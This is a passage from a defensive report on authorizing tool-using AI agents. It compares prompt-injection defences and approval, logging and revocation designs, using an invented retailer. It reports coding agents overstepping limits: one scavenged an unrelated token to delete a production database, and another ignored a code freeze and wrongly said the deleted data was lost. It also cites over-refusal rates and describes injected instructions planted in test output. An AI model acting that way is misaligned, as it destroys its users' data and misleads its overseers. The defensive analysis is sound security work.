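Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with prompt injections planted in the data, the policies cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, they cut it from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task completion stayed about the same on both.

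In those runs the software approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore stopped nothing, and the low figures depended on the model writing sensible policies even after it had read the attacker's text. With updates switched off, the rate on AgentDojo was 2.5% with only the first policy. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, the rate was zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the review would not have been much work.

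**Conseca** writes its policy once, before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the example policy lets the agent send mail only from the user's own account, only to addresses at the company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It also forbids deleting mail. Within these limits, a misled agent could still do harm by sending any text to any colleague under that subject.

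Tsai and Bagdasarian tested an agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro on 20 file and email tasks, five times each. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average with no policy, 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion, 12.0 with Conseca, and none under a fixed policy that banned all changes. To test security, they planted an email with instructions to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in urgent emails. They tested one attack and did not report a general attack success rate.

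**MiniScope** doesn't ask a model which permissions are necessary. It compares the methods (individual operations) that each OAuth scope allows and arranges the scopes from narrow to broad. It then solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

Here *x*ᵥ is 1 if the system selects scope *v* and 0 otherwise, and the selected scopes must cover every call in the agent's plan. The penalty for selecting a scope is the number of methods it allows. Overlap makes the problem harder, since 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

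The agent's plan may already reflect a prompt injection, so MiniScope requires the user's approval for any new scope. If a malicious email causes the agent to try to delete messages, a user who asked only for a reply sees a request for full access to the mailbox and can refuse. But MiniScope doesn't check the arguments of tool calls, so once the user has allowed sending, the agent can send email to anyone.

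Zhu and colleagues measured how small the permission sets were, but not attack success or task completion. On synthetic requests for ten real applications, models that chose scopes themselves often chose too many. For plans that spanned several applications, GPT-5 chose scopes that allowed 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's, while Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model, chose scopes that allowed 2.19 times as many. Using the same method, they found that ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 were enough for its advertised functions. MiniScope increased running time by 1–6%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it prompted for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on the user's habits.

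Which scope is "smallest" also depends on the formula used to measure it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best answer is unique. Suppose the retailer's agent needs one customer's delivery date and can get it with permission to read either everything about that customer or the delivery dates of all customers. Neither permission includes the other. Counting the methods each permission allows can't settle which is safer, and it also ranks a scope with one deletion method as smaller than a scope with five reading methods.

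**CapScope** deals with tasks that several agents share. Suppose a developer asks for a bug fix, and a coordinator directs one agent to run the tests and another to edit the code. An attacker has planted a message in the test output that tells any agent reading it to replace a signing key in a source file. A policy for the whole task must allow edits to source files, since the fix requires them. CapScope gives that permission only to the editing agent, so the agent that reads the test output can't replace the key.

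Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small Python repairs, using the model qwen3.5-flash. They put injections in five places, such as the project's documentation and its test output, and ran each arrangement 75 times.

| Permissions | Attack carried out | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden paths and commands | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
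| A policy for the task, shared by all the agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The fixed list had almost no effect because the attacks used ordinary project operations. The drop from 33 successful attacks to 3 is far too large to be chance, but the test covered only five small repairs and one model, so it doesn't show how CapScope would perform on a long project. All three successful attacks came through an instruction file that the agent loads automatically. Agents spent some of the extra time repeating calls that CapScope had refused.

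### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are old models, so results with them may no longer hold. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) repeated the Progent test with an open-weight model and also found that attacks succeeded less often.

Repeating it with the newest models is less informative. When Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, ran AgentDojo's standard attack against an agent with no defence, it failed, so a success rate of zero with Progent switched on would have proved nothing. They measured how much unnecessary access each defence leaves open instead. For AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, they generated thousands of tool calls, most of which the tasks didn't need, and asked the defence whether it would allow each one. Their leakage score is

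leakage = weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all unneeded calls

A reversible read has a weight of 1, and an irreversible action that affects money or other people has a weight of 27. A list of permitted tools with no limits on arguments scores 35.5%.

With Claude Sonnet 5 writing its policies, Progent scored 10.3% (lower is better) when each distinct call was counted once. It would have allowed every call the attacker needed in 34 of the 609 attacks. The score was 3.4% when the test repeated the calls at each stage of the task, because Progent tightens its rules as the agent works. When Progent kept its first policy throughout the task, the 10.3% rose to 16.1%, so the policy updates improve security, provided nobody misuses them.

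This test covers Progent but not Conseca, MiniScope or CapScope. CapScope's own results are from 2026. Conseca's figures come from a prototype on an old model, and they are better evidence for the idea than for any particular number.

### Keeping untrusted text from the policy generator

If the policy generator reads an attacker's text, the attacker can ask for permissions as well as actions. For example, an attacker might write in a ticket that the order is a duplicate and the refund must go to a new card. The generator could then write a policy that allows this refund, and the enforcement point would approve the call because the policy allows it. Conseca and CapScope prevent this by fixing the policy before the agent opens any untrusted content. Progent lets its generator read tool results and relies on approval to catch any expansion of permissions, so its automatic approval setting is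 risky.

For the retailer, the trusted inputs are the clerk's request, the clerk's identity, and the order's number and payment record. The ticket's text is untrusted, and so is the order's delivery note, because the customer wrote it.

Some of the data these systems treat as trusted may be unsafe. Conseca's prototype trusts file names and email addresses, although Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that an address could hide instructions. CapScope's generator also reads file names, and the tests didn't include malicious ones.

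However, the generator can't account for steps that depend on what the agent reads. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must adjust a rent payment to match a landlord's notice. The correct amount, 1,200, follows from a file that an attacker could have altered. In Sharma and colleagues' test, Progent allowed the payment to be changed to 1,200, but also to 0.01. CaMeL, a defence that tracks where each value came from, blocked both changes.

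*Trident* partly solves this problem for payments. It fixes the form of the rule at the start (a single payment to a vendor on file) and fills in the details later from a trusted record. The vendor's name can then come from an email, but the account number comes from the company's own list. If the amount appears only in the email, no trusted record can confirm it. The retailer doesn't have this problem with refunds because it knows what each customer paid.

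### The cost of wrong denials

A strict policy will sometimes refuse a call the task needs. If each call has an independent 1% chance of a wrong refusal, the probability that a task of 30 calls meets at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

To keep that figure below 5%, the error rate per call must be under about 0.17%. The risk is lower for short tasks. A ticket that takes six calls has about a 6% chance of a wrong refusal, which would still affect about 60 of the retailer's 1,000 tickets a day.

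Real errors aren't independent. One bad rule may block the same call in every ticket of a certain kind and leave the others alone. Nor does every refusal ruin a task, because the agent can often find another way. Sharma and colleagues' results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the access decisions show how loosely the two are connected:

| Defence | Leakage | Legitimate calls refused | Tasks completed, without → with the defence |
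|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant (a model judges each call) | 8.1% | 8.8% | 85.6% → 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 41.5% | 86.6% → 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 22.7% | 87.6% → 87.6% |
| AC4A (a model writes one policy per task) | 11.1% | 30.9% | 85.6% → 50.5% |

The differences in leakage are within the margin of error, but the differences in completed tasks are substantial. Progent and AC4A leave about the same amount of access open, so security scores alone would give a buyer little reason to prefer either. However, AC4A reduces the share of tasks completed by 35 percentage points, while Progent does not reduce it.

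Letting the agent judge for itself whether a request is authorized, instead of using policies, has the same problem. *SudoBench* (2026) gave models pairs of requests, one authorized and one not. Even when given information about who was asking, GPT-5.4 and three other models refused 98–100% of the unauthorized requests but carried out only 33–61% of the authorized ones.

False denials also weaken security later, because an administrator with a queue of stuck tickets will be tempted to grant everything. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers should report false denials alongside the attacks they prevent. The retailer can measure its own rate of false denials before it starts blocking calls. For a few weeks, the enforcement point could log the calls it would have refused, and clerks could mark which of them were legitimate.

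### What an agent does within its permissions

One objection is that these controls limit what an agent can reach, but not what it does there. CapScope's editing agent must be able to change the faulty source file, so it can also put a back door in that file. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attacker from persuading a shopping agent to prefer one permitted product over another. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, similarly distinguishes having permission from being justified in using it, and proposes adjusting an agent's authority as evidence about the agent changes.

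The objection is right about permissions that only name a tool, but a policy that also restricts the tool's arguments controls part of how the agent uses the tool. For example, the rule that refunds go back to the original card prevents a stranger who learns an order number from profiting from it, so only the real customer has a reason to lie to get a refund.

Limits on totals restrict repeated actions. For instance, capping agents' refunds at $3,000 a day would slow down an attacker with fifty false tickets. Cedar evaluates each call separately and keeps no count, so the payment service has to supply the running total. It must also reserve each amount before approving it, or two simultaneous refunds could both pass the check and together exceed the cap. The limit should be a condition in the `permit` rule because Cedar skips any rule it can't evaluate. If the total were missing, skipping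 a `permit` would block the refund, whereas skipping a `forbid` would remove the limit.

Data-flow limits restrict an agent's actions according to what data it has read and where that data came from. After the agent has read an internal document, the retailer could block any message to an outside address for the rest of that session. It could also require that the address for a reply come from the order record and never from the ticket. Google's VPC Service Controls apply a coarser version at the edge of a company's cloud systems, and Hemrajani reports a preview that covers agent identities. CaMeL applies a finer version to individual values, which reduced the share of tasks completed from 86.6% to 64.9%.

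These limits don't prevent all harm. The agent can give a customer wrong advice in a message it is allowed to send, or hide a confidential figure in an innocent-looking sentence. A permitted command can also run unchecked code. The test program in CapScope's example loads the project's own files, so Bouras and colleagues still recommend isolating the process from the rest of the machine. The customer who lies about a parcel still gets $180. The retailer could require a person's approval for refunds above some amount, but for smaller ones it can only calculate the worst case, which is $9,000 if staff take three days to notice a run of false claims.

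## Approving risky actions and limiting irreversible damage

The retailer can calculate how much false refunds could cost. Damage from an agent that works on a live database is harder to limit, because one mistaken command could delete every order. In three cases since July 2025, coding agents working for their own users deleted data or interrupted a service, with no attacker involved.

### Three cases without an attacker

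In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, which sells tools for making and hosting software. The app's test and live versions shared one database. SaaStr reports that the agent had direct access to this database and deleted 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles without needing a special credential. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters, but the warnings were only text in a prompt and could not block the deletion.

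The agent then wrote that the data was beyond recovery, but Lemkin recovered it (Fortune, 2025). Replit has since separated test databases from live ones. According to Replit, its agent can't modify a live database and reads live data from a read-only copy. But if the agent changes the structure of the test database, for example by deleting a column, Replit makes the same change to the live database when the user publishes a new version of the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but a user who approves one carelessly could still lose data.

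PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. A coding agent in the editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy for testing, when a credential didn't match. The agent searched for another credential, found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, in nine seconds.

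Reports differ on whose token the agent used, but it was PocketOS's own, and nobody had given it to the agent for this job. PocketOS's founder, Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he had created the token himself to add and remove web domains. Railway's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), agrees that the agent found it on the user's machine. However, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who described an AI "granted" a token with full permissions.

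The token gave access to everything in the account. Crane complains that every Railway token has full permissions, but Abdelwahab lists narrower ones limited to a single workspace, project or environment, and concedes that the broadest was the easiest to create. Crane is still partly right, because apart from a system for outside apps, Abdelwahab lists no token limited to one kind of operation. A token limited to the live environment might therefore still have allowed the deletion.

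Railway kept the volume's recent backups with the volume, so deleting the volume deleted them too. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway also had disaster backups at another site, and it had recovered the data by 27 April, according to a post by Crane in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API and extended it to backups.

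There are conflicting accounts of a disruption at AWS in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that a 13-hour outage occurred after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes without oversight. The report relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. In the Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, employees said that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval.

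Amazon blames the event on "misconfigured access controls". It says the event affected one service, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It does not mention any lost data, and it calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon has since required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

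Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the permissions rather than the agent. But by both accounts the engineer's access was too broad, and Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have caused the disruption. Whether or not the agent made a bad decision, the fix is to give it its own, narrower role and require a second person to approve production changes.

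Lemkin and Crane both published apologies that their agents wrote afterwards. These are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on the company's own incident log and distinguishes overeager agents, which go further than the user would approve, from agents that misjudge what an action will affect. One agent in the log hit a login error and began searching for other tokens, much as PocketOS's agent did.

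*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, excluding duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Prompt injection contributed to 21 of the cases, and wrong actions by the model to 130. Of the cases that showed harm or a working attack and had a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable. The true share is probably lower, since people are more likely to report a disaster than a mistake they quickly undid.

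### Sorting actions by impact and reversibility

Suppose the invented retailer also uses a coding agent to maintain its order system. For each action either agent can take, the retailer should ask how much damage the action could do and how to undo it.

| Action | Possible damage | Can the retailer undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | A clerk reads a bad draft | Yes | Allow |
| Send a reply | A customer gets wrong advice or private data | No | Allow, using only public articles |
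| Refund up to $150 | The retailer pays a false claim | Rarely | Allow, with a daily cap |
| Refund more than $150 | The retailer pays a larger false claim | Rarely | Ask a supervisor |
| Change the test database | A developer loses some work | Yes | Allow |
| Change the live database's structure | Orders disappear or the shop stops working | From a backup | Approve a plan and grant temporary access |
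| Delete live records | Orders disappear | For seven days, if deletion is delayed | Staff only |
| Delete backups | The retailer can't recover from other mistakes | No | No agent, ever |

The retailer can make some actions easier to undo and then let agents take more of them without asking for approval. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less.

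This doesn't help with actions that affect the outside world immediately. The retailer could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, but once it sends one customer another customer's address, it can't undo the disclosure.

### Putting production and backups out of reach

Naming databases "test" and "live" doesn't separate them if one credential works on both. The retailer should keep the databases in separate cloud accounts and give the coding agent a role only in the test account. It should also remove live credentials from any machine where the agent runs. PocketOS's agent was working in staging, but it could reach production because of a token in a forgotten file.

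Backups belong in a third account, where the programs that write new copies can't delete old ones. If the retailer copies its orders at 2 am and an agent deletes them at 4 pm, the retailer loses 14 hours of orders. The restored database would also lack refunds made in those hours, so the support agent might pay them again. Before switching the agent back on, the retailer would have to compare the orders with the payment service's records. After PocketOS restored the old backup, recent customers no longer had accounts in its database, but the payment company was still billing them. A practice restoration would reveal such problems before an emergency.

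Delaying permanent deletion gives staff time to notice a mistake. With a 48-hour delay, data that an agent deletes at 6 pm on Friday is permanently lost at 6 pm on Sunday, before anyone returns to work. Seven days would be safer, and Replit keeps removed production databases for that long. The system should alert the database's owner immediately, and the agent must not have permission to shorten the delay. The delay must also apply to every deletion method, including the API that agents normally use.

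### Granting high-risk permissions for minutes

Sometimes the coding agent will need to change the live database. The retailer can use temporary elevation, which grants a powerful role for one job and then withdraws it:

1. The agent requests a particular role for a particular job, such as adding a delivery-date column to the orders table.
2. Someone other than the person who assigned the job approves the request, in a system the agent can't operate.
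3. The identity service issues a token for that role, valid for 15 minutes.
4. The agent makes the change, and the token expires without anyone having to remember to cancel it.

If the agent needs this access twice a week, it holds the permission for 30 of the week's 10,080 minutes, or about 0.3%. For the rest of the week, a mistake or a stolen credential can't change the live database. NIST notes that such just-in-time access is not yet used everywhere.

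A short time limit doesn't make a broad role safe, because even fifteen minutes is 100 times as long as PocketOS's agent took to delete the volume. The temporary role should therefore allow the agent to add a column but not to delete a table. The token must also last long enough for the job, because a token that expires halfway through could leave the database in a state that neither the old nor the new version of the software can use.

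### Who sets the rules

The person responsible for a resource should decide which actions on it need approval. At the retailer, the head of payments could set the $150 threshold, and the owner of the order database could set the rules for changing the database. The security team could add minimum rules that no other team can relax. The agent's developers shouldn't be able to loosen the rules alone, since they are under pressure to keep the agent running smoothly.

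Letting each user set the rules works less well. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants were asked to approve each action, others relied on a model to review them, and a third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money and deleting things. Setting rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but this group's rate of blocking overreaching actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group asked about every action.

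Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decision. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went through, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. But it suggests that a rule protects people better if it settles the question in advance, as a company's ban on deleting backups does.

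Users also make permanent rules just to stop the prompts. In a 16-person study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 participants used "Always Allow" this way and only three read prompts carefully. The paper's system limits each "Always Allow" grant to a boundary, such as one folder or the company's email addresses. The retailer could similarly let a supervisor give one day's approval for all refunds on a damaged batch of kettles, with each refund capped at the price of a kettle.

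### What an approver must see

Suppose the agent proposes a $240 refund. The supervisor should see:

- the order, the amount and where the money will go
- what the customer paid and any earlier refunds
- who asked for the refund, with a link to the ticket
- whether the retailer could get the money back
- what else the agent has done for this customer

These details should come from the order and payment services, not from the model. The approval should cover only that payment, so the payment service refuses it if the agent changes the amount or destination. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also warns against letting a request skip approval based on the agent's description of where the request came from.

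The supervisor needs the customer's history because actions that look harmless separately can cause harm together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that approving actions one at a time can't reveal the combined harm. The $150 threshold should therefore apply to the customer's total recent refunds. Otherwise, three $140 refunds would go through without approval.

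Coding agents often give approvers much less information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Zhong and colleagues describe how a routine command to build a program can run a malicious component that reads the user's login key. The prompt shows nothing unusual, so even a careful reader would approve it.

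*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends making it clearer whether an action is reversible. It also suggests letting people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, if a developer refuses a command that deletes a table, the agent might try to delete it another way.

### The number of prompts and approval fatigue

Suppose the retailer's agent handles 400 refund tasks a day, with six tool calls in each. If a person had to approve every call, they would get 2,400 prompts a day. Spending ten seconds on each would take about 6.7 hours, and ten seconds is too short to check a ticket properly. If only refunds above $150 need approval, and they make up 5% of the total, there would be 20 prompts a day. A supervisor could spend two minutes on each and finish in 40 minutes.

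People also pay more attention to prompts when there are fewer of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent and each saw one permission prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the retailer required approval for every tool call, a supervisor would reach 50 prompts during the ninth refund.

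The testers worked in a practice environment and might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic also used the results to promote an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the experiment measured people's behavior directly instead of relying on their own accounts, as surveys do. In a survey of 107 software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default.

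Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But NIST compares the effect of repeated permission prompts to attacks that send someone login requests until they approve one without thinking.

Asking for approval less often can also let harmful actions through. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated several approval policies, assuming that each prompt made the user more likely to approve the next one. When the system asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, and in most of these the harmful action never triggered a prompt. The figures depend on assumptions about fatigue, but an approval threshold can't stop harmful actions that fall below it. At the retailer, 380 refunds a day would go through without approval, and a dishonest customer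 who guessed the threshold could ask for $149.

The retailer could also check a random 5% of the smaller refunds after paying them, which would add 19 reviews a day. If an attacker made 50 false claims, the chance that none would be sampled is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. But if reviewers recognised only 13.6% of the false claims they saw, as in the coding experiment, the chance of missing all 50 would be about 71%. The sample is therefore useful only if reviewers have time to investigate.

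An automated reviewer doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment it blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, and adding the testers' judgment would have blocked only six more. In Anthropic's harder test of 52 real overeager actions, an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17%, often because it treated a vague request as permission. Because the reviewer is also a model, it can supplement but not replace the fixed limits on what an agent can reach. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

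### Approving a whole plan in advance

A person can also approve a plan once instead of approving each step. The supervisor or developer sees the plan's goal and can notice a bad combination of steps that would look harmless separately. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce consent fatigue. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to pay more attention to plans, although many of those rejections may be about how to write the software rather than safety.

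Suppose the coding agent plans to back up the orders table, add a column for delivery dates, fill it from an old table, and leave the old table for staff to delete a week later. Once the table's owner approves the plan, the policy enforcement point should let the agent perform only those operations on those two tables. If the approved plan exists only as text in the prompt, the agent can ignore it, as happened with Lemkin's warnings.

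A plan can't cover everything the agent will encounter. PocketOS's agent hit an unexpected credential error, which called for a new decision. If the retailer's agent has a similar problem, the enforcement point should refuse anything outside the plan, and the agent should submit a revised plan with the change marked.

Approving a plan in advance also works badly when important details depend on what the agent reads later. A supervisor can't approve "issue the appropriate refund" without knowing the amount. The retailer could let the agent read the ticket and order first and ask for approval before a large payment. Salerno and colleagues cite a study of 48 people who preferred confirmations during a task to a single confirmation at the end. For the database change, the owner could approve the plan first and check the new column before any customer uses it, while the old table still exists.

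## Logging, revoking and testing access

Once the coding agent has changed the orders table, the table's owner can compare the result with the approved plan only if something other than the agent recorded each step. The same applies to refunds. Suppose the invented retailer's support agent refunds $180 on order 7319, and a month later an accountant asks why. The payment service might have kept only this:

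```
2026-12-05 12:01 REFUND 180.00 OK account=support-shared
```

The entry has no order number, and several programs use the account. The accountant could work with this one:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T12:01:07Z",
  "request": "req-88213",
  "user": "clerk-114",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "agent_version": "2026-11-30.2",
  "task": "ticket-5521",
  "delegation": "del-40977",
  "token_hash": "9f2c71e0",
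  "action": "issueRefund",
  "resource": "order-7319",
  "arguments": { "amount_usd": 180, "destination": "original card" },
  "decision": "allow",
  "rule": "clerk-refund-v12"
}
```

The logged version identifies the model, instructions and tools the agent was using, so an investigator can check whether bad refunds began with an update. The logged rule shows why the payment service approved the refund. The service should record refusals in the same detail, because a run of them may be the first sign of an attack.

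Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose a similar minimum in a draft that an IETF working group has since adopted under another name. Their list omits the agent's version but adds any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any revocation with its cause. They also repeat the rule from OAuth's security guidance that a service should log a token's identifier or hash, never the whole token. If a log contains a whole bearer token, anyone who can read the log could use the token until it expires.

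*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes also recording what each tool returned and which inputs led to which later decisions. Without those links, the accountant could see that the agent paid an undeserved refund but not which message led to it. The links are the most expensive part of the log to store and search. Tool outputs also contain customers' details, so the retailer could log only a reference to each ticket or document the agent read and leave the text where access controls already protect it.

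### Attributing an action to an agent and a task

If the agent impersonated the clerk, the payment service would log only `clerk-114`, with no mention of the agent. A typing mistake by the clerk, a misjudgment by the agent and a prompt injection would then all produce the same log entry. The retailer could look for a matching call in the agent's records, but an attacker who controls the agent may control those too. With delegation, the service can copy both the clerk's name and the agent's name from the token into the log.

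Even then, the retailer may not know which job an action belonged to. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) gives an example of one agent that has two jobs at once and makes six calls to shared tools. An investigator could sort the calls by tool or by trace (an identifier that links a request to the calls it sets off), but neither reliably identifies the job, since one job can use several tools and produce several traces. If nothing else in the log narrows it down, the six calls could be assigned to the two jobs in 2⁶ = 64 ways.

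Mishra and Sharad prove that this holds for any log that doesn't record the job. Two histories that differ only in something unrecorded must leave the same records, so the retailer can't fill the gap afterwards with better analysis.

A session number doesn't solve the problem either, because one job may produce several sessions when the agent retries, and a sub-agent usually has sessions of its own. Mishra and Sharad have a gateway attach a delegation identifier to each call as it happens and record which delegation created which. An investigator can then look up every file that the agent and its sub-agents touched while handling one ticket. The method shows what happened under a delegation, but not whether anyone intended it. Mishra and Sharad both work for Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log analysis software, but their argument applies to any vendor's logs.

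*Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a broken chain in which agent A gives a task to agent B, B uses an outside component to fetch sensitive data, and the log shows B's call but not that A started the task. The paper suggests measuring the share of actions whose full chain an investigator can recover. If the retailer checked 200 refunds and could trace 188 back to a clerk or a payment rule, it would score 94% and should look for what the other 12 have in common. *SARC* (2026) also proposes recording separately which agent chose the action and which one made the call, because either may be at fault.

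### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

The policy enforcement point or the payment service should write the log entry, since the agent could leave out its own mistakes. The agent's identity should not have permission to change or delete entries. Otherwise an attacker who takes over the agent can erase the evidence, as in the Five Eyes agencies' scenario, where the patching agent deleted the firewall logs. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, NIST's NCCoE also wants logs that agents can't tamper with.

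The log should also be stored where it will remain after the agent stops running. Another IETF draft, on audit architecture, notes that a short-lived agent may produce records that last long after its process ends.

A hash chain makes tampering visible. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint, and the logging service computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

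*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

If someone changes entry 500, its fingerprint and every later one no longer match. Someone who can rewrite the whole log could recompute every fingerprint, so the retailer should copy the latest one to a separate account every minute. An intruder could then change only the last minute's entries without being noticed. The fingerprints can't be used to detect entries that were false when the service wrote them, or actions that were never logged.

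### How long a revoked token keeps working

Many access tokens are self-contained, so the payment service can check the issuer's signature and the expiry time without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the service can keep accepting a token after the retailer has revoked it. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) warns that an already stolen access token may work for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the user's account and revokes the refresh tokens.

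A service can check with the issuer whether a token is still active. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard way to do this. The service sends the token to the issuer, which returns its status as active or inactive, usually with its scopes and expiry time. The service may cache this response for a while to reduce traffic, but during that time it may accept a token that the issuer has revoked.

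Suppose the retailer's agent makes 30 calls a minute around the clock. The table shows how many more calls it could make after the retailer revokes its access.

| Method | Longest delay | Further calls | Requests to the issuer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, checked locally | 60 minutes | 1,800 | 24 renewals |
| 5-minute token, checked locally | 5 minutes | 150 | 288 renewals |
| Ask the issuer, reuse its answer for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 15 | Up to 2,880 checks |
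| Ask the issuer about every call | None for new calls | 0 | 43,200 checks |

If the retailer revokes access at a random moment, the first two methods allow half as many further calls on average. All four depend on the issuer also refusing to renew the token.

Checking every call with the issuer makes the issuer a point of failure. If it goes down for 20 minutes, the payment service must either refuse every refund or accept tokens it can't check. Only about a third of agents with 60-minute tokens would need to renew during the outage, while all agents with five-minute tokens would stop within five minutes. The retailer could check each refund with the issuer, since a mistake there costs money, and rely on five-minute tokens for searches of its public articles.

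Fast revocation mostly limits damage that builds up over many calls, such as when a thief copies addresses one order at a time. PocketOS's agent deleted the company's data in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to have revoked its token.

### Revocation signals between services

The issuer can also notify services of a revocation before they next check for one. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) defines standard messages for this (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025). Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* reported that the foundation had approved CAEP as a final specification, along with the framework that delivers the messages.

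Suppose the retailer disables the support agent, which also has a session with the courier. The retailer's login service sends the courier a signed "session revoked" message that identifies the session and gives the time the retailer ended it. The courier then ends its session with the agent. Other messages report a new or cancelled credential, a change in the details a token carries, or a change in risk level (low, medium or high). Cappalli and Tulshibagwale intend the messages for "human or robotic users", so the standard can cover agents.

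The message only helps if the courier acts on it. Kasselman and colleagues' draft forbids recipients from using cached tokens or decisions that a revocation notice has made invalid. But the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) lets a product comply without supporting every use case in the profile, so the retailer should ask the courier which messages it accepts and how quickly it responds. *Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) lists Google, Apple, IBM and Okta among CAEP's adopters. It also lists SGNL, where Tulshibagwale is chief technology officer. The list doesn't show whether these companies send signals about agents.

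Microsoft has used a system based on CAEP that lets services reject tokens before they expire. Its tokens normally last an hour, but this system allows them to last up to 28 hours in programs that support the signals. Microsoft had tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its products less reliable without removing the risk.

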